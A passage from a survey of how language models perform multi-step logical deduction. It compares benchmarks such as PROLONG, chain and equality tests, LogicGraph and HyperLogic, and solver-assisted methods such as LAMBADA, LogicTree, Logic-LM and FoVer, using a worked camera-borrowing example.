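
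### A stated rule and a stored fact

Combining a fact from the weights with a rule in the prompt is much easier. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, the network behind RuleTaker, on such problems. In one, the prompt states that mammals have belly buttons, and the network has to judge whether a whale has one, drawing on its weights for the fact that a whale is a mammal. The prompt also contains distractors, such as a statement that fish don't have belly buttons.

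The network scored 99.7% when the prompt stated the link between whale and mammal, and 88.8% when it didn't. Without any of the prompt's statements, it scored 65.2%, so it could get some answers from its weights or by guessing. Talmor and colleagues then tested it on the links themselves, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. They also repeated the original test with invented properties, such as belonging to "group-1", which its weights could hold no information about.

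| Network's answers about the links | Real properties | Invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| All wrong | 13.0% | 7.1% |

When the researchers added the correct links to the prompt wherever the network had got them wrong, accuracy on real properties rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. Most errors therefore came from gaps in the stored facts, and the network was good at combining a rule with the facts it had.

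This task needs only one lookup from the weights. "Whale" and "mammal" both appear in the prompt, so the network just has to check the link between them. The question about Boyne's birthplace needs two lookups, because the network has to find a name that isn't in the prompt and then use it for the second.

### What writing out the first step repairs

The fine-tuned models went from chance to good accuracy once they could write the spouse's name. They had already stored both facts and could follow the rule, but they lacked a way to pass the result of one lookup to the next. Testing a model on single facts therefore overstates what it can do with them in a direct answer. A forward chainer derives everything that follows from its facts and rules, whereas training can store individual facts without most of what they imply. This may also make stored knowledge hard to update, because correcting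 one fact does not necessarily correct the answers that depend on it.

Written steps don't help if the first fact is missing or wrong, and they are less useful when the model has to search for the right facts. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both predate reasoning models, a prompt with thousands of facts. They asked the models to compare two entities whose attributes could be inferred only through other entities. Guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini scored 37.3% with direct answers and 12.0% with written steps. Many of its errors with written steps came from concluding that the facts didn't settle the question. A small transformer scored 99.3% with direct answers after training on the same facts long past the point where it fit them. It had inferred most of the missing attributes during training, which shows that extended training on a fixed set of facts can sometimes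 store their consequences as well.

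## Tests of current reasoning models on controlled deductions

When the prompt states every fact and rule, a reasoning model should be able to handle a deeper proof by writing more steps. Researchers test this on computer-generated problems because a generator can set the exact depth and a solver can supply the right answer. An earlier standard benchmark, PrOntoQA (Saparov and He, 2023), has proofs of up to five steps. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, the paper that introduced it, describes models that take valid steps but choose badly when several are possible.

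Proofs of five steps are now too short to show where models fail. Two studies from 2026 test much longer proofs, and their results seem to conflict. In one, most of the reasoning models score close to chance once the depth passes 10. In the other, models small enough to run on a home computer almost always give the right answer for chains of 128 rules.

### Prolog programs up to depth 22

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, created PROLONG, a collection of 2,400 problems. Prolog is a programming language whose basic programs consist of facts and Horn rules about objects. For example, the rule

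```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
```

means that p holds for any X and Y if q holds for Y and X, in that order, and s holds for X. This notation avoids the ambiguities of English, but a model has to keep track of which object goes where.

The programs contain no negation and no loops, and only one rule can prove any given kind of statement. A reasoner therefore never has to choose between rules, which removes the difficulty described in Saparov and He's "Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners".

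For every even depth from 0 to 22, the generator produced 100 programs, each with one provable and one unprovable query. Depth is the length of the longest path from the query down to a fact, which is also the number of rounds forward chaining needs. To create the unprovable query, the generator copied the facts the proof needs, substituted other objects, and changed one fact so that the proof fails. It then shuffled all the facts and rules. A Prolog interpreter takes about half a second on even the largest program.

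Eight reasoning models from February to April 2026 had to answer without a solver. They scored close to 100% on shallow problems. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. Its accuracy stayed high up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate until depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near 50%, the score for guessing, at depth 22. Most of the other models approached 50% beyond depth 10. The programs were short enough for the models to read. Their median length was 133 tokens at depth 0 and about 62,000 at depth 22, and every model accepts at least 256,000.

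### How much work a deep proof takes

The rules have about two premises on average, and each premise needs its own proof, so the amount of work grows much faster than the depth, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple linear chains. These are the medians for each program.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
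| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

The proof of a provable query uses every rule in the program and about half of the facts, because the other half are the altered copies for the unprovable query. At depth 22, the proof takes about 2,400 rule applications and 3,200 facts. If a model applied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete 91% of the proofs at depth 10 but only 9% at depth 22. The steep drop in accuracy is therefore compatible with a sound procedure and a small error rate. Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a robust version of the algorithm, and this holds even if small errors explain the drop, because a robust procedure would not fail this often on large problems.

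### The drift towards "unprovable"

As the problems got deeper, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more often, as did GPT-5.5 to a lesser degree. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models default to this answer when a proof gets too long for them to follow.

Occasional oversights could have the same effect. Missing one necessary fact makes a provable query look unprovable, but no number of missed facts changes the answer to an unprovable one. A model that overlooked each of the 3,200 facts with a probability of 0.1% would reject 96% of the provable queries at depth 22 and still be right about the unprovable ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern at that depth, rejecting 97 of the 100 provable queries and answering 91 of the 100 unprovable ones correctly. When the hand-set network for SimpleLogic ran out of layers, its only errors were rejections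 of provable queries.

However, the models' short outputs suggest that they often stopped early. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth. At depth 22, 20,000 tokens is about eight per rule, and a single statement in these programs takes about seven. The models could barely have listed all the conclusions once, let alone checked 3,200 facts.

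The experiment capped output at 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise accuracy, especially on deeper problems. A higher cap probably wouldn't help the four models that stopped far below it unless something also made them use the extra tokens. The two Qwen 3.5 models, however, wrote more as depth increased and often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, where the median program has only about 2,500 tokens.

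### Separating depth from length

In PROLONG, deeper problems are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths within each one, so the text is the same length whether the query needs ten rounds or none. The table shows average accuracy for four open models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Qwen 3.5 models and Qwen 3.6.

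| Depth of query | Original programs | Median tokens | Fixed-length programs | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether the query is one of the facts. Accuracy on this lookup fell from 99.1% to 85.5% when the fact was in a longer program. Increasing the depth from 0 to 10 without changing the length reduced accuracy by another 17 points. In a statistical analysis of the fixed-length results, length and depth had significant effects of similar size.

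The control doesn't separate depth from the amount of work, because a deeper query still needs more rules and facts from the same program. It also leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether length and depth contribute equally to the failures of the strongest models.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong missing fact

Each unprovable query in PROLONG fails because of one altered fact, so researchers can check whether a model that answers "unprovable" has found the reason. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 84 unprovable queries. Al-Negheimish and colleagues sorted its explanations as follows.

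| Explanation | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Names the fact that is really missing | 34 |
| Blames something else that is in fact provable | 21 |
| Vague or incomplete | 15 |
| None, only the verdict | 14 |

GPT-5.5 therefore named the missing fact in 40% of its correct "unprovable" answers. The vague and missing explanations don't show whether it had found that fact, so the clearest evidence that it reached right answers for wrong reasons is the 21 cases in which it gave a different explanation. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI provides only a summary of the model's reasoning and GPT-5.5 itself sorted the explanations.

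DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes its full reasoning available, did worse. It identified the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. In most of the others, it reached the right verdict without establishing why the query was unprovable. A model biased towards answering "unprovable" will get many such verdicts right, so a test must also include provable queries to reveal the bias.

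### Small models and chains of 128 links

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open models with at most 27 billion weights and reached a very different conclusion about long proofs. Their problems use random tokens as names and one-premise rules such as "If X₀ then X₁". The model has to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

| Type of problem | What the researchers varied | Correct answer |
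|---|---|---|
| A single chain | 1 to 128 links | Always "True" |
| A 4-link chain with unrelated rules | 1 to 128 unrelated rules | Always "True" |
| A 5-link chain with a contradiction | Position of the contradiction, number of unrelated rules | Always "Indeterminate" |

The problems with a contradiction include X₀ as a fact, a statement that X₂ is false, and a question about X₅. A model has to derive X₂ from X₀ before it can detect the conflict.

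Seven of the models were *instruction-tuned* (trained to follow requests) and were expected to answer briefly. All seven scored 100% on the 128-link chains. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored at least 85%, and the other scored 70%. Unrelated rules caused some errors, and the lowest score was 65%, from a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. On contradictions, the instruction-tuned models scored almost zero, while the reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Islam and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for these models is contradictions rather than chain length.

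A program that always printed "True" would have scored 100% on both the plain chains and the chains with unrelated rules, and 0% on the contradictions. Four of the seven instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly the same. They never fell below 95% on either kind of chain, and together they got only one contradiction problem right. The other three made more mistakes when there were many unrelated rules, so they did not always answer "True". But they could have got their perfect scores on plain chains either by answering "True" each time or by following the links.

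Other evidence makes it doubtful that the instruction-tuned models followed the chains. Islam and colleagues limited the models' output to 128 tokens, far too few to write out 128 steps, so the models had to answer more or less directly. When the larger models in Vompa and Tammet's tests answered directly, they were already at chance by depth 2, although those problems had rules with several premises. In theory, a network can cover 128 single-premise links in seven rounds of path doubling, but the 128-step experiment doesn't show that any of these models did so.

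The researchers partly address this problem in their limitations, where they write that comparisons between the types of problem may reflect a preference for certain answers and call for balanced labels. But the flaw also affects the plain chains on their own. Because none of these chains has a missing link, a model could score 100% without checking the links. Removing one rule from half of the chains would fix this, because a model that always answered "True" would then score 50%.

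The reasoning models' results are somewhat better evidence, because most of these models answered "Indeterminate" on many contradiction problems and so were not giving the same answer every time. But each setting had only 20 trials, so even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%. Islam and colleagues also excluded answers that ran out of space, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score of 100% at 128 links comes from only three trials.

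### Is "True" wrong when the premises conflict?

The low scores on contradictions are also hard to interpret, because the instructions did not specify "Indeterminate" as the answer when the premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible. Forward chaining would also derive X₅ from X₀ and the five rules, without using the statement that X₂ is false. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a model might detect the contradiction and still answer "True", depending on how it interprets the instructions.

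The order of the statements makes no logical difference, so its effect on scores is more informative. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 90% when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first. Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion weights, scored 60% and 25% respectively. The version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights did better when the contradiction came first. Each position had 20 trials, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

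### Why the two studies disagree

Depth is a poor measure of the work a deduction involves. The longest chain, at 128 links, is more than five times as deep as a problem of depth 22, but its number of rules falls between those of the median PROLONG problems at depth 10 (95 rules) and depth 12 (about 203). Most of the models in PROLONG started to fail at roughly this size.

| | 128-link chain | PROLONG, depth 10 | PROLONG, depth 22 |
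|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 128 | 95 | 2,425 |
| Facts | 1 | 268 | 6,381 |
| Premises per rule | 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Queries with a proof | all | half | half |

The other differences also favour the chains. A rule with two premises gives a model two statements to check, each of which may lead to more branches, whereas a single chain has only one place to continue from. PROLONG's altered facts closely resemble the ones the proof needs, while the unrelated rules in the chain problems were designed to share no names with the chain. Finally, the Qwen 3.5 models failed in PROLONG mainly by running out of tokens, but the accuracy figures for the chains exclude trials where that happened.

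PROLONG is better evidence about long deductions because it has equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries. The results on the chain problems, even if taken at face value, would show only that small models can follow a single path when there are no competing paths.

### Chains of equalities

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simple links like those in the chain problems, but with both "yes" and "no" as correct answers. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, they gave models a list of equalities between variables, such as a₁ = a₂ and a₂ = a₃, and asked whether two of the variables are equal. They chose the equalities at random from all possible pairs and varied how many there were. They defined depth as the number of equalities on the shortest path between the two variables.

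The table shows each model's error rate with 144 variables, at whichever density of equalities gave it the most trouble.

| Model | Highest error rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, in the non-reasoning group | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | about 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1% |

Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2 cut its highest error rate from over 90% to about 1%. Without reasoning, it was wrong about 4% of the time when the text stated the equality directly, 58% of the time at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would be wrong only half the time, so the last figure is worse than random, although Zheng and colleagues call it near-random. Any two variables with a path between them are equal, so the model must have answered "no" in most of these cases. This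 resembles the lean towards "unprovable" in PROLONG, but here it appears after two steps and with reasoning turned off.

DeepSeek-R1's error rate also grew with depth, from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. That is about a twentyfold increase, whereas a constant chance of error at each step would have only a little more than doubled the rate. Later steps may be harder, or long paths may occur in problems that are difficult for other reasons. With 200 variables, R1's error rate rose above 10% at some densities, even when each conversation contained only one question.

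Random equalities rarely produce very long shortest paths, so a problem with 144 variables usually requires far fewer than 144 steps. The results still show that recent reasoning models can reliably follow short chains of single-premise links scattered through a long list.

Zheng and colleagues also rephrased the problem for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode. Asking about connected parts of a graph instead of equal variables clearly reduced its errors, although the logic was the same. Stating the rules for equality or adding worked examples made little difference. The model seemed to have learned what equality means but did not apply it consistently across the two versions.

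### Finding one proof or all of them

In PROLONG, only one rule can prove each kind of statement. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, introduces 900 problems with 2 to 19 valid proofs each and an average depth of about 6. For instance, a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort might each be enough to get someone into a vault. The problems also use forms of argument beyond Horn rules, such as concluding B from "A or B" and "not A".

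The researchers asked each model to find as many independent proofs as possible. Another language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked them. This checking system agreed with human experts on 98.8% of individual steps.

| Model | Found at least one valid proof | Average share of valid proofs found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.2% | 45.8% |
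| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 88.0% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 17.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro found 70% of the proofs when a problem had two to four, but only 48% when it had eight or more. As depth increased, all the models that Wu and colleagues compared became less likely to find even one proof, and the share of proofs they found often fell earlier and faster.

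The models are from 2025, so the numbers may already be out of date. The difference between the two columns still matters for forward chaining, because an answer of "not provable" requires ruling out every route. If a model usually finds only some of the routes, its failure to find a proof is weak evidence that none exists. LogicGraph doesn't test this directly, since all its queries are provable.

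Wu and colleagues found that most errors were faulty inferences or steps without enough premises, while relatively few were errors in understanding the text. When a model couldn't connect the premises to the conclusion, it tended to generate a false intermediate statement that made the proof look complete. The models in *LAMBADA* made the same kind of error on ProofWriter several years earlier.

### More writing and deeper reasoning

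Longer reasoning doesn't always get deeper into a proof. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how deep into a proof a model's correct statements reached. Answering "true" earns no credit by itself. The problems combine modus ponens with "and" and "or", and the hardest have proofs of depth 11 and 11 distractor premises.

| Model | Average depth reached, out of 11 | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
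| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 10.5 | 16,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 10.3 | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 7.8 | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 6,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.9 | 700 |

Claude Opus 4.5 got almost as deep into the proofs as Qwen3 with about a fifth of the tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, wrote more than Claude but got less than half as deep. Fu and colleagues conclude that such training can pass on the length of the reasoning without its logical content. The best models nearly complete the proofs. This fits with the results on PROLONG, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still accurate at depth 12.

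A model can also reach the right answer after writing a wrong step. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared every intermediate step with a reference solution in 6,000 trials. Each task required a model to track between 5 and 50 changes to a grid, to the values of seven variables, or to alliances and rivalries among ten agents. The last task is the closest to forward chaining, because each new relationship can imply others.

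Overall, 14.5% of correct answers followed at least one step that differed from the reference solution. In the task with alliances, the share was 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they got only 25 and 13 answers right, out of 400 each. The researchers checked 20 such cases by hand and found none in which the model had taken a different valid route.

Chapra and colleagues describe these answers as lucky guesses. That is plausible for the alliances, where the final question concerns only one pair of agents. Luck is less likely for the grid, where the model must give the positions of all nine entries. There, it may have written down one state incorrectly and then recovered.

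All five models failed at most of the alliance problems, in 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Chapra and colleagues suggest that the transformer architecture may be responsible. But they tested only older models and no reasoning models, which they call the study's main limitation. Recent reasoning models make very few errors on chains of equalities, which also require following implied relationships. This makes an architectural limit less likely, though the two tasks are not the same. Even marking each agent's position in the text helped with the alliances, raising Claude's score at 15 updates from 0% to 20%.

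### Newer models and problems that require search

Even year-old results can give a misleading impression of current models. Lin and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy on ZebraLogic, a collection of constraint puzzles, dropped sharply once there were more than ten million possible solutions. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that three newer models each scored at least 98.5% on 200 ZebraLogic problems. It also introduces two sets of harder problems in Chinese.

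| Problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATBench | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| FOLIO | 85.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| HyperLogic-Base | 77.6% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| HyperLogic-Hard | 13.7% | 3.0% | 9.3% |

The scores on FOLIO may reflect mistakes in the answer key as well as in the models' reasoning. An audit cited in *HyperLogic* found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's logical translations, and correcting the answers changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nearly perfectly on the two puzzle collections but failed on deep PROLONG problems. Good results on puzzles evidently don't guarantee that a model can complete a large deduction, even one that never requires it to choose between rules.

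Each HyperLogic problem describes a situation with many conditions, and the model has to work out which combinations the conditions allow, for example by listing or counting them, rather than by forward chaining. The 195 problems in the Base set have about five questions each, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers all of its questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6% of the individual questions right. Claude Opus 5 came second on the Base set, solving 74.2% of the problems, and first on the Hard set, solving 15.6%.

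Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors on the Base set were mistakes in listing the possible cases. Misreadings of the rules accounted for only 12% to 26%. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol left out valid cases at least 2.4 times as often as it added invalid ones. The listing mistakes come mostly from incomplete searches, as do the missed proofs in LogicGraph and the overlooked facts in PROLONG.

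For some models, a short search was associated with wrong answers. On the hardest third of the Base problems, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of about 73,000 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. GLM-5.3 wrote slightly more when it was wrong, so telling every model to write more would not necessarily help.

The 100 problems in the Hard set have so many connected possibilities that working through them in writing is impractical. None of the seven models solved more than 16% of them directly, but all did much better when they could write and run code.

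## Handing the chaining to a program

A conventional program can carry out every inference in these tests exactly, so one remedy for long proofs is to let the model do only part of the work. A program can run the search and ask the model for single steps, the model can translate the text into logic for a solver, or the model can write a program of its own and run it. All of these arrangements can handle the following problem, which is the worked example from the opening section put into English:

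> Dana is a student. Dana has paid the club fee. Every student who has paid the club fee is a member. Every student has a campus card. Every member is insured. Anyone who is insured and has a campus card can borrow a camera. Can Dana borrow a camera?

### A program runs the search

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) found that DeepMind's language models were fairly good at single inferences but poor at several in a row. The largest, with 280 billion weights, averaged only 13.6% above chance on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. The paper's system therefore has the model make one inference at a time. In each round, the model selects statements from the text and then draws a conclusion from them, and a program adds that conclusion to the text.

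| Round | Selection | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana is a student; Dana has paid; the rule about members | Dana is a member |
| 2 | Dana is a member; the rule about insurance | Dana is insured |
| 3 | Dana is a student; the rule about campus cards | Dana has a campus card |
| 4 | Dana is insured; Dana has a campus card; the rule about cameras | Dana can borrow a camera |

When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts. They switched to having the model score every statement in the text, and the program took the highest-scoring one each time, so a selection could contain only statements from the text. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) keeps this restriction. Its inference step receives the selected statements but not the question, so the model can't skip to an answer that the question suggests, though it can still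 draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from the statements. The selection step receives the question, so a guess about the answer may affect which statements the model picks.

On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion weights scored almost three times as high in this loop as when answering directly, and almost twice as high as with a chain of thought. It also often beat the 280-billion-weight model.

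The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, and its last inference is the answer. With only three rounds, the answer about Dana would be that she has a campus card. Creswell and colleagues left deciding when to stop for later work and assumed that the question can always be answered from the text. Because the loop picks only one promising set of statements per round, it can't show that a query is unprovable.

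*LAMBADA* runs the search backward, using four tasks for the model. *Fact Check* looks for a fact that settles the goal. If there is none, *Rule Selection* finds the rules whose conclusion matches the goal, and *Goal Decomposition* turns the premises of one of them into new goals. *Sign Agreement* checks whether the rule's conclusion affirms or denies the goal. On the camera problem, the search goes like this:

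1. No fact says whether Dana can borrow a camera, but the last rule is about borrowing one. The new goals are that Dana is insured and that she has a campus card.
2. Being insured requires being a member, which requires being a student and having paid. Both are facts.
3. Having a campus card requires being a student, which is a fact.
4. The rule says that such people *can* borrow a camera, which agrees with the goal, so the program returns "proved". If the rule had said "cannot", it would have returned "disproved".

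The program stops and returns "unknown" if no rule leads to a proof or if it reaches a preset depth. However, it relies on the model to find the rules, so if the model overlooks the rule about insurance, the program returns "unknown" for a provable statement.

### How LogicTree combines the directions

*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) uses a mainly forward search and stores every conclusion in a shared list. The program starts from one fact, prompts the model for the rules that fact could help satisfy, and follows one rule at a time. If a rule still lacks a premise, the model searches the list for it.

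Suppose the program starts from "Dana is a student" and tries the rule about campus cards first. It adds "Dana has a campus card" to the list and moves on to the rule about cameras. That rule also requires that Dana be insured, which isn't in the list yet, so the program backs up and tries the rule about members. The other premise of that rule, that Dana has paid, is already in the list, so the program derives that Dana is a member and then that she is insured. When it returns to the rule about cameras, it can complete the proof only because the branches share a list, which still contains the campus card from the abandoned branch.

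The method also makes each choice smaller. Picking three statements out of thirty at once means choosing among 4,060 combinations, whereas finding the rules that fit a given fact takes one pass through the rules.

He and Roy ran their own versions of the earlier methods with the same models on five sets of logic problems. The table shows the average share of problems for which each method produced a correct proof.

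| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Selection-Inference | 55.8% | 70.4% |
| LAMBADA | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| LogicTree | 75.7% | 95.6% |

With GPT-4o, the selection loop did slightly worse than an ordinary chain of thought, so splitting a proof into single steps doesn't help if the program searches badly. GPT-4o in LogicTree scored 7.6% higher on average than o3-mini, an early reasoning model, working on its own. These models are old, and newer ones search much more within their own chains of thought, so the table is better evidence about the search methods than about what current models need.

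### When each direction wastes effort

When many rules apply, forward search wastes steps on conclusions unrelated to the query. This is manageable for a conventional program, but with a language model, each conclusion takes at least one more run and lengthens the text used for the next selection. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, removed unnecessary steps from correct forward proofs by GPT-4 and found that the model often used irrelevant premises.

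Backward search is worse than forward chaining when many rules lead to the goal but few apply to the facts. Suppose the club's rules list twenty groups who can borrow a camera, such as staff, visiting artists and former members with a permit. A program that starts from the goal may have to check nineteen of them before it reaches insured people with campus cards, and checking each group may mean proving several further goals. The program needs only four steps if it starts from the facts about Dana.

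A backward search can reduce this work by trying rules in a good order. *LAMBADA* tries shorter rules first because they usually have fewer premises to prove. Liu, He and Song (2024) point out in *Bi-Chainer* that this can make the search try an unhelpful rule first. In the example, "Staff can borrow a camera" is the shortest rule, but it doesn't help Dana. Their program switches between forward and backward chaining whenever it finds several ways to continue, and uses conclusions from one direction to narrow the choices in the other. With GPT-4, it scored 8.9% higher than Selection-Inference and 6.3% higher than LAMBADA, in relative terms, on ProofWriter problems of depth 5.

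On law-school admission questions, however, both one-directional methods did worse than chain of thought. These questions often ask which arrangements satisfy a set of conditions, and a search through if-then rules is poorly suited to finding them.

### The model translates and a solver infers

In these systems, the model still makes every inference. *Logic-LM* (2023) gives all of the inference to a solver. The model translates the problem into a formal language, the solver finds the answer, and a final stage puts the answer back into English. In Prolog, the camera problem becomes:

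```
student(dana).
paid(dana).
member(X)  :- student(X), paid(X).
card(X)    :- student(X).
insured(X) :- member(X).
borrow(X)  :- insured(X), card(X).

?- borrow(dana).
```

Prolog chains backward from the last line, so the model no longer has to choose which rule to apply or when to stop. *Logic-LM* guarantees that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *LINC* (2023) uses a similar design with a theorem prover for first-order logic, which also covers statements that Horn rules can't express.

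Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, use a solver to check reasoning that a model has already written. A language model turns the premises and conclusion of the written argument into a short Python program, and the solver Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. If *p* stands for all the premises together and *q* for the conclusion, then *q* follows from *p* exactly when

*p* ∧ ¬*q*

can't be true. Suppose a model writes, "Dana is insured, and anyone who is insured and has a campus card can borrow a camera, so Dana can borrow a camera." The solver would find that the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because this argument never establishes that Dana has a card. The conclusion is correct for the full problem, but the stated reasons don't support it.

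The formal language itself can be an obstacle. In tests with GPT-4o on ProofWriter, Pei and colleagues found that only 50.5% of Logic-LM's translations ran, compared with 97.0% of those from their own system, FoVer. They suggest that FoVer does better because models have seen a lot of Python in training and because its prompts get the model to identify the parts of the argument before writing code. FoVer gave the right verdict on 95.5% of the problems and Logic-LM on 37.0%, but Pei and colleagues had turned off the original Logic-LM's fallback, which uses a chain of thought when a translation doesn't run.

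GPT-4o with a chain of thought scored 43.5% on the same test. He and Roy report 73.5% for the same model and benchmark, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which problems and prompt researchers choose.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the last rule in the camera problem instead read, "Only people who are insured and have a campus card can borrow a camera." Insurance and a card are then necessary for borrowing, but they may not be enough. The correct translation is two rules, borrow→insured and borrow→card, and we then can't prove that Dana can borrow a camera.

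A model that misreads "only" would produce the same last rule as before, `borrow(X) :- insured(X), card(X)`. The solver would then prove that Dana can borrow a camera. Every step of the proof would be valid, but the translated rule would be more generous than the club's actual rule. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake, so someone would have to compare the translation with the English sentence.

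Other translation errors prevent the solver from finding valid proofs. If the model writes `card` in one rule and `campus_card` in another for the same thing, the solver treats them as unrelated and can't connect the two rules. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) found that duplicate definitions like this caused most of the solver systems' errors on standard benchmarks.

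A translation can also be accurate but incomplete. If the text said "Dana is an undergraduate" instead of "Dana is a student", a person would still conclude that she can borrow a camera. The solver would start with `undergraduate(dana)` and `paid(dana)`, find no rule that applies, and stop. It would need the fact that undergraduates are students, which the text leaves out because it is obvious.

FoVer gives the model a separate place to add such *common knowledge*. The program rejects additions that contradict the premises or simply state the conclusion. The table shows how this affected GPT-4o's accuracy. The last two rows come from REVEAL, a collection of language models' answers to general questions. People labelled whether the reasoning in these answers was logically correct.

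| Problems | Model without a solver | FoVer, no common knowledge | FoVer, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5% | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA questions | 79.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue questions | 55.0% | 70.0% | 74.2% |

Adding common knowledge helped with reasoning about general questions but hurt on ProofWriter, where the text already contains everything a proof needs. GPT-4o without a solver still judged the StrategyQA answers far more accurately than FoVer did.

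Models that reason in ordinary English can fill such gaps without a special place to do it, but they may also add assumptions where none are needed. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that Bob is green, then concluded that he isn't white, reasoning that people in logic problems typically have one main colour. The problem doesn't include that assumption, so the right answer was "unknown".

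How often models translate correctly depends on how directly the text expresses its logic. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 translate problems for a solver, the solver reached the right answer on 91% of PrOntoQA problems and 83% of ProofWriter problems, which programs generate from fixed sentence patterns. The share fell to 74% on FOLIO, which people wrote, and to 43% on questions from law-school admission tests. These figures aren't exact measures of translation quality, since a wrong translation can still give the right answer. Their system therefore translates only the sentences that the model can translate with confidence and leaves the others in English. No solver can read this mixture, so the language model goes back to making the inferences itself.

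### Written steps compared with solvers

Early solver systems outperformed models that wrote out their own steps. According to Wang and colleagues, the reported gains on ProofWriter with GPT-4 were 11.55 points for Logic-LM and 26 points for LINC. Some of the advantage may have come from extra attempts, because Logic-LM lets the model revise its translation after an error message and LINC takes a majority vote among several translations.

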